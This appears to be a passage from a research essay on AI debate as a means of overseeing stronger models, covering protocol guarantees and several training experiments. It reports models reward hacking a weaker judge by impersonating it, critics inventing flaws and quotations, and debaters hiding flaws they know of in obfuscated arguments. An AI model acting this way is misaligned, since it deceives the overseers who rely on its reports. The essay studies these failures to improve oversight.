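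The second debater only has to understand how the claim depends on the steps, because that determines how often to pick each one. It doesn't have to estimate whether any step is true. If 40 of 60 papers are supposed to support a claim that is false, at least ten of the 40 must be wrong, so a random pick among the 40 finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time. If the claim also depends on one further point, the second debater should pick that point a fifth of the time and divide the rest of its picks equally among the 40 papers.

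A debate with a limit of ρ and d rounds exposes a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so a dishonest debater could win 63 debates out of 64. The judge therefore has to repeat the debate and reject the answer if the first debater loses even once. With 191 repetitions, the chance of catching a wrong answer is at least 95%. For ρ = 10, the judge would need 2,995 repetitions. By comparison, if every claim rests on 60 papers, a full check would cover 216,000 items.

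| | Prover-estimator debate | Random checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the critic does | Gives a probability to every combination of steps | Rejects arguments that are too delicate, and otherwise picks a step at random |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over many questions | Every question separately |
| When honesty is the best strategy | When the estimator responds well to the prover | Whatever the other debater does |
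| What happens to a sound argument that is too delicate | It earns very little | It loses at once |

The guarantees for random checking are stronger. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. They expect this to make training more stable. The number of debates needed also roughly matches the lower limit they prove for protocols that treat human judgement as a black box.

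Like the old protocol, the new one assumes that an honest first debater can answer every step in its argument correctly and has an argument below the limit. It also depends on the judgement of the person at the end. The theory treats human judgement as the standard of truth, so by definition it is never wrong. If people misjudged 1% of the final claims, with independent errors, an honest debater would get through 191 debates without a loss only about 15% of the time. A judge could allow a few losses before rejecting an answer, but would then need more debates to catch a dishonest debater.

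Stability can still be needed when there is only one debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater and have one AI system prove its answer to a checker, partly because debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. One version of their method works if the answer stays the same when a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong. For example, an argument that can survive errors in any 10% of its steps has a stability parameter of at most about 10. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, the checker may have to check them all.

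Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement. People make mistakes, so an answer that a few mistakes would overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest asking several people the same question, or asking it in different words, and taking the majority answer. As with majority votes among pieces of evidence, this helps only if the people don't all make the same mistake.

### Debaters who have to learn how the judge decides

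All of these theorems assume that the debaters know how the judge will react to an argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its debaters face a series of questions, see only the judge's verdict on each debate, and must work out from these verdicts which answers are correct. The paper doesn't study prover-estimator debate, but its results raise a doubt about training any two systems as opponents.

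In one example, the judge always reaches the right verdict if the first debater uses a good argument, but the second debater can decide the outcome if the argument is bad. If the first debater starts with a wrong answer and a bad argument, and the second never challenges it, the first keeps winning and has no reason to change. Lechner and colleagues show that this can happen even when both debaters play optimally, in the sense of losing as few debates as possible in the worst case. The second debater's worst case is facing a good argument every time, when it loses whatever it does, so by that standard never challenging is as good as any other strategy.

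Scoring the second debater only on the debates it could have won fixes this example but doesn't work in general. In another example, opposed debaters can still give wrong answers half the time under this scoring, while two debaters that cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. These examples are artificial, and cooperation wouldn't help much if both debaters wanted to deceive the judge. But the examples show that a zero-sum game doesn't always bring out the truth quickly, even when the judge is perfectly reliable.

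An unreliable judge makes learning much harder. In ordinary online learning, a system is told the correct answer after each guess, and if 100 of those corrections are wrong, it makes roughly 100 mistakes plus a smaller number that depends on the problem. In a debate, the system sees only the verdict. Lechner and colleagues show that if cooperating debaters would make five mistakes with a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts can cause on the order of 500 mistakes.

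## Experiments: do people and trained models hide flaws they know of?

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the debater defending it may have known about the flaw and made it hard to see, as hotels do with parking fees, or neither debater may have been able to find it, as in the argument about RSA-2048. The judge makes the same mistake in both cases, so researchers can tell them apart only by also checking who knew where the flaw was. In one laboratory experiment with people, the design made clear who knew. Four AI studies from 2026 didn't check this, and most of their tasks involved flaws that a capable critic could find.

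### True reports that are hard to read

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, had 294 people play a game at Harvard Business School. In each of 30 rounds, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report it truthfully to another player, the receiver, but could choose how many numbers to split it into, up to 20. A 3 could appear as "3" or as 7, −9, 10 and −5, which add up to 3. The receiver then had a minute to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was higher, whatever the secret number was.

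If receivers assumed the worst of long reports, unravelling would lead every sender with a number above 1 to report it simply. Instead, most senders with low numbers sent long reports, and receivers guessed too high.

| Secret number | Senders who used at least 15 numbers | Receivers' average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 72% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 39% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 14% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 9.6 |

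When senders gave 20-number reports, the average secret number was 3.5 and the average guess was 4.1. Some of that gap arose because the computer guessed at random for receivers who ran out of time. Excluding those rounds, receivers still guessed about half a point too high. This was enough to make long reports profitable for senders with low or middling numbers.

When Jin and colleagues asked players afterwards what the average number behind the longest reports had been, only 12.6% guessed too high. The average answer was 2.5, well below the true figure of 3.6, so on reflection most players were more suspicious than they needed to be. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for receivers' mistakes, that they didn't realise why a sender would choose a long report, much as myopic buyers don't think about add-ons.

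In a statistical model of the guesses, adding players' measured overconfidence improved the fit much more than adding the measured share of naive players. Of the 160 players who also took a test with four 20-number sums, 34% overestimated how many they had got right. Suppose a receiver hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7. She should doubt her arithmetic, because senders with a 7 seldom send long reports, but an overconfident receiver will guess 7 anyway. Warning people that complexity is a bad sign may therefore do little good if they trust their own reading of the complex report.

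Experience didn't solve the problem either. Both players learned the secret number after every round, yet senders with a 1 lengthened their reports from an average of 14.5 numbers in the first ten rounds to 16.0 in the last ten. Receivers became somewhat more accurate but kept making mistakes. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, senders could only reveal their number or say nothing, and repeated feedback brought play close to unravelling. People seem to learn to distrust silence more easily than a sum they think they have worked out. The judge of a long argument is in the same position as the receivers who had to work out a sum.

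The game is a good model of a seller who knows exactly what it is hiding. It also resembles debate in that the receiver has every number needed and lacks only the time or skill to add them up. But the sums were quite manageable. Players who finished in time got about 72% of them right in the separate test, and a calculator would have removed the difficulty. The experiment shows that people make a known fact hard to check when they benefit from doing so. It can't show how they would behave if they knew their number was low but couldn't work out what it was.

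### Training a solver against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one AI system learns to earn high scores from another, which acts as the judge. Reward hacking means earning those scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

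A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles. As the solver, it answered a competition maths problem, and as the critic, it argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

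When the solver trained on the judge's scores with no critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The two-point gain is small and comes from only a few training runs. The researchers think the stability matters more than the gain, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

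Without a critic, the solver learned crude tricks. It wrote remarks in the judge's voice or declared that the problem was faulty. By 60% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic in nearly all its answers. This is obfuscation, but it doesn't show whether the solver knew about a flaw, because a fake endorsement works just as well for a solver that has made a mistake without noticing. Kenton and colleagues didn't ask the solver which of its steps were wrong.

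They came closest to this question when they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training, it worked through a problem and then jumped to a final answer that its working didn't support. The solver had introduced these flaws itself, and they were easy to see. Occasionally it even wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training continued, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, apparently because this was the easier way to win. That is encouraging, but it happened on problems the solver could learn to solve and explain. Arguing honestly might not be the easier way to win when the correct answer has only a long, fragile argument.

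### Knowing that an answer is wrong

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

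This resembles the honest debater's position when an argument is obfuscated, but the researchers suggest simpler explanations. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. The critic's task was also broader than in an ordinary debate, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

The judge ruled only on the final answer, and a solution can contain a faulty step and still end with the right number. A critic who found a real mistake might therefore also have to persuade the judge of the correct answer. Neither version of the experiment rewarded the critic for naming a false step, so we can't tell from the results whether the critic knew where the flaws were.

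The tasks make obfuscated arguments unlikely. A solution to a competition problem is short enough to read in full, and the critic was the same model as the solver, with private space to work in. The critic could check every line or solve the problem again from the beginning, whereas neither method would find the false step in an obfuscated argument.

### Critics that invent flaws

Hidden flaws were a less common failure in these experiments than critics convincing judges that sound solutions were flawed.

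Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it was winning on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed in those trials, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post, which has the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters to insist that solutions contained catastrophic errors. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Telling the critic to act as an "honest broker" made no difference by the end of training, because the reward favoured attacking every answer.

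A smaller experiment from July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, had the same problem. It used a Qwen model as both solver and critic, a weaker Llama model as judge, and a standard set of competition maths questions. In the version with four turns, the critic learned to say in its first turn that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge was rejecting far more correct solutions than before. The solver still became more accurate, and its final accuracy was between that of a solver trained on the judge's scores alone and that of one trained on the correct answers. These results come from a single run of each version, and the model could already solve most of the problems at the start. The researchers didn't report whether the critic believed its own objections, but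 when it attacked a correct solution, there was no false step for it to know about.

This behaviour is unsurprising when a critic gains 2 points for raising any doubt that changes the verdict. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not greatly troubled by it in principle. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Only the solver's first answer matters after training, so they are willing to let the critic lie if this makes the solver more careful. But they worry that limiting how much the critic can write, to prevent bluffing, may also prevent it from explaining subtle mistakes.

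Their argument explains how the July solver could improve while its judge got worse. If a judge is so easily swayed that it accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but a solver still wins three times as often with a correct solution. That advantage disappears when the judge can't tell obfuscated arguments from sound ones.

Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws. In preliminary trials, this did no better than training with no critic. They give few details, and since their problems all had findable answers, the result is weak evidence about whether draws would help when neither side can find the flaw.

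### Picking the best of many arguments

Training AI systems is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated its effects by generating many arguments and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker Qwen model, acting as the judge, then estimated the probability that each solution was right. Choosing the solution it rated highest out of 10 or 20 shows roughly what a solver would learn to do if trained against that judge.

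The main experiments covered 28 questions of three types: programming problems, grid puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, and adding a reply from the solver improved accuracy further. The reply also helped on the grid puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. Kenton and colleagues also found that a reply helped, using a deliberately weakened judge.

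The two studies differ on whether the critic needs to improve along with the solver. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the most effective critiques added almost nothing to accuracy on average. In the DeepMind study's preliminary trials, a critic that didn't learn did no better than no critic. The difference may be due to the tasks or to the much stronger pressure of real training, but neither study establishes the cause.

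Individual questions give more evidence about who could find the flaws. In one programming problem, a token moves at random around a network of points arranged in N arms, each M points long, that meet in the centre. The program must calculate the average number of moves the token needs to visit every point. Sonnet proposed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the correct answer of 20 for the problem's example, where N and M are both 2.

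Two critiques tested the formula on the simplest network with two arms, a centre with one point on either side. The formula gives 6. The weaker critique also gave 6 as the true figure, dismissed the match as an accident, and could only assert that the formula was "almost certainly wrong". The judge still put the chance that the program was right at 59%. The stronger critique gave the true figure as 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

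The true figure is 5. The first move always reaches one of the outer points. The token then returns to the centre and has an even chance of going to the other outer point next, so it needs two round trips on average, or four more moves. The stronger critique had therefore found an input on which the formula fails, but it gave the wrong value for the correct answer, and the judge didn't notice. The weaker critic was in a similar position to an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, because it was sure there was an error but couldn't demonstrate it, although a few lines of careful arithmetic would have been enough to find the error.

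The other question comes closer to an unfindable flaw. A factory can buy two kinds of machine, and the program must find the greatest output the factory can afford. To find the cheapest mix for a given output, Sonnet's program compares two possible mixes and discards every option on one side of the more expensive one. This works only if costs fall steadily to a minimum and then rise. Even in the strongest critique, the only objection was that costs might not follow this pattern. The critique included two examples, but by its own account the program handled both correctly.

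Yet a small example makes the program fail. Suppose a large machine makes ten units and costs $9, and a small one makes one unit and costs $1. The cheapest way to make 24 units is to buy two large machines and four small ones, for $22. The program first compares buying eight small machines with buying 16, which cost $26 and $25 once the large machines still needed are included. It then discards every option with fewer than eight small machines, including the cheapest one. With a budget of $22, it therefore wrongly concludes that the factory can't make 24 units.

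So the critic knew which part of the program to suspect and lacked only an example to prove it. Finding one was harder because Arcadia Alignment had turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, so critics often had to look for flaws as they wrote. By the time they found a real flaw, they had already claimed several that didn't exist, which made the judge suspicious. A critic that could run the program on a few thousand random inputs would probably have found a failure within seconds, but there is no such shortcut for the argument about RSA-2048.

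### Small models in prover-estimator debate

Among these studies, only Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. They trained separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the prover and the estimator, and later tried models with three and eight billion parameters. More capable commercial models replaced the human judge at the end of each debate.

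The models learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou report degenerate strategies, but that description seems too strong for these measurements. The prover in the smallest model hardly changed during training, and they note that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's steps had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave every step a probability of about 0.5, even though it could read the passage.

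The set-up also differed from the theoretical protocol. The estimator gave a separate probability for each step instead of a joint distribution, and it was rewarded for accurate probabilities instead of receiving the opposite of the prover's score. The researchers argue that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, not just from the models' size. That may be right, but it is hard to judge from models that couldn't break a claim into relevant steps.

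The experiment shows almost nothing about obfuscation, because the answer to each question was in the passage, where a competent reader could find it. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They recommend testing long arguments with hidden flaws and unequal checking effort only after the basic training works.

### An experiment to tell the two failures apart

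Researchers can find out whether a debater knows where the flaw in its argument is, without waiting for better training, by offering it a reward for pointing to the flaw. The design below is original, and a simple version would work with people.

An invoice has 64 lines, each containing a multiplication such as 37 × 48 = 1,776. One line is wrong, so the total is wrong too. One player defends the total, another disputes it, and a judge who can check only a few lines decides who wins. The researchers tell both players that the total is wrong. In half the debates, they also tell the defender which line is wrong. The judge sees the same invoice either way.

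After the judge has ruled and the scores are final, the researchers offer each player money for naming the line that is wrong. Each pair plays only once, so the defender has no reason to keep it secret for a later game.

The researchers then vary how hard the flaw is to find by changing how many lines the players have time to check. A player who can check n of the 64 lines, and guesses among the rest if all n are correct, will name the wrong line with probability (n + 1)/64.

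| Lines a player can check | Defender who knows the wrong line | Defender who doesn't, or opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63 | 100% | 100% |
| 31 | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 1.6% |

If the players can check only seven lines, the opponent will usually fail to find the error and the judge will often accept the total, whether or not the defender knows where the error is. The two cases can be told apart by the paid answers, though not by the number of wrong verdicts. A defender who is hiding a known flaw will name it in the paid answers however hard the search is. If neither player knows the flaw, both will name it less often as the search gets harder.

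Some of the invoices should be correct, and the players should be told that some are and paid for correctly saying that no line is wrong. Otherwise the judge could do well by rejecting every invoice. Correct invoices would also show how frequently opponents invent errors, and the AI studies suggest they will do so often.

For AI systems, the researchers could use claims about prime factors instead of sums. They would multiply two primes themselves, so they would know which claim was false. They could make the factors harder to find by choosing larger primes. The products could range from 30 digits, which an ordinary computer can factor very quickly, to the size of RSA-2048. As with the invoices, they would give the factors to the dishonest debater in only half the debates.

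An AI system can be rewarded in training instead of paid. The researchers could train a copy of the debater to name false steps in a separate set of arguments, much as Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to recognise wrong answers. A copy that fails to name the false step in a debate might know which step it is and withhold it, or might not have learned how to report it. The researchers can check this using the debates in which they revealed the factors. If the copy doesn't name the false step in those debates either, the training hasn't got it to report what it knows, and its failure to name the step in other debates is little evidence that it doesn't know it.

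The result would also improve an existing way of predicting whether debate will help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of debaters and judges on code and logic problems. Debate helped in three, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once a critic had spoken. The paper recommends testing for both conditions before using debate. But the opponent in the invoice game always knows that the total is wrong, so it would pass the first test and could still lose. A third test should measure how often the critic can name the flaw.

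Planted errors may not resemble the flaws in debaters' own arguments. In a second stage, researchers would collect arguments that won debates for wrong answers during training, then reward copies of both debaters for naming the first false step in each. Experts with plenty of time, or a proof checker for mathematical arguments, would decide whether the copies had named the right step. Barnes and Christiano could have used such a test in their physics debates, where the belief that nobody could find the flaws rested on informal judgement.

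If the winning debaters can often name false steps that their opponents missed, they know of flaws they could hide, and questioning them may help. If neither side can name the false steps, the researchers should give both more computing time and try again. Flaws that turn up after a modest increase were hard to find but not obfuscated. If both sides still do no better than guessing where the flaws are, however much computing time the researchers can provide, the arguments are obfuscated.
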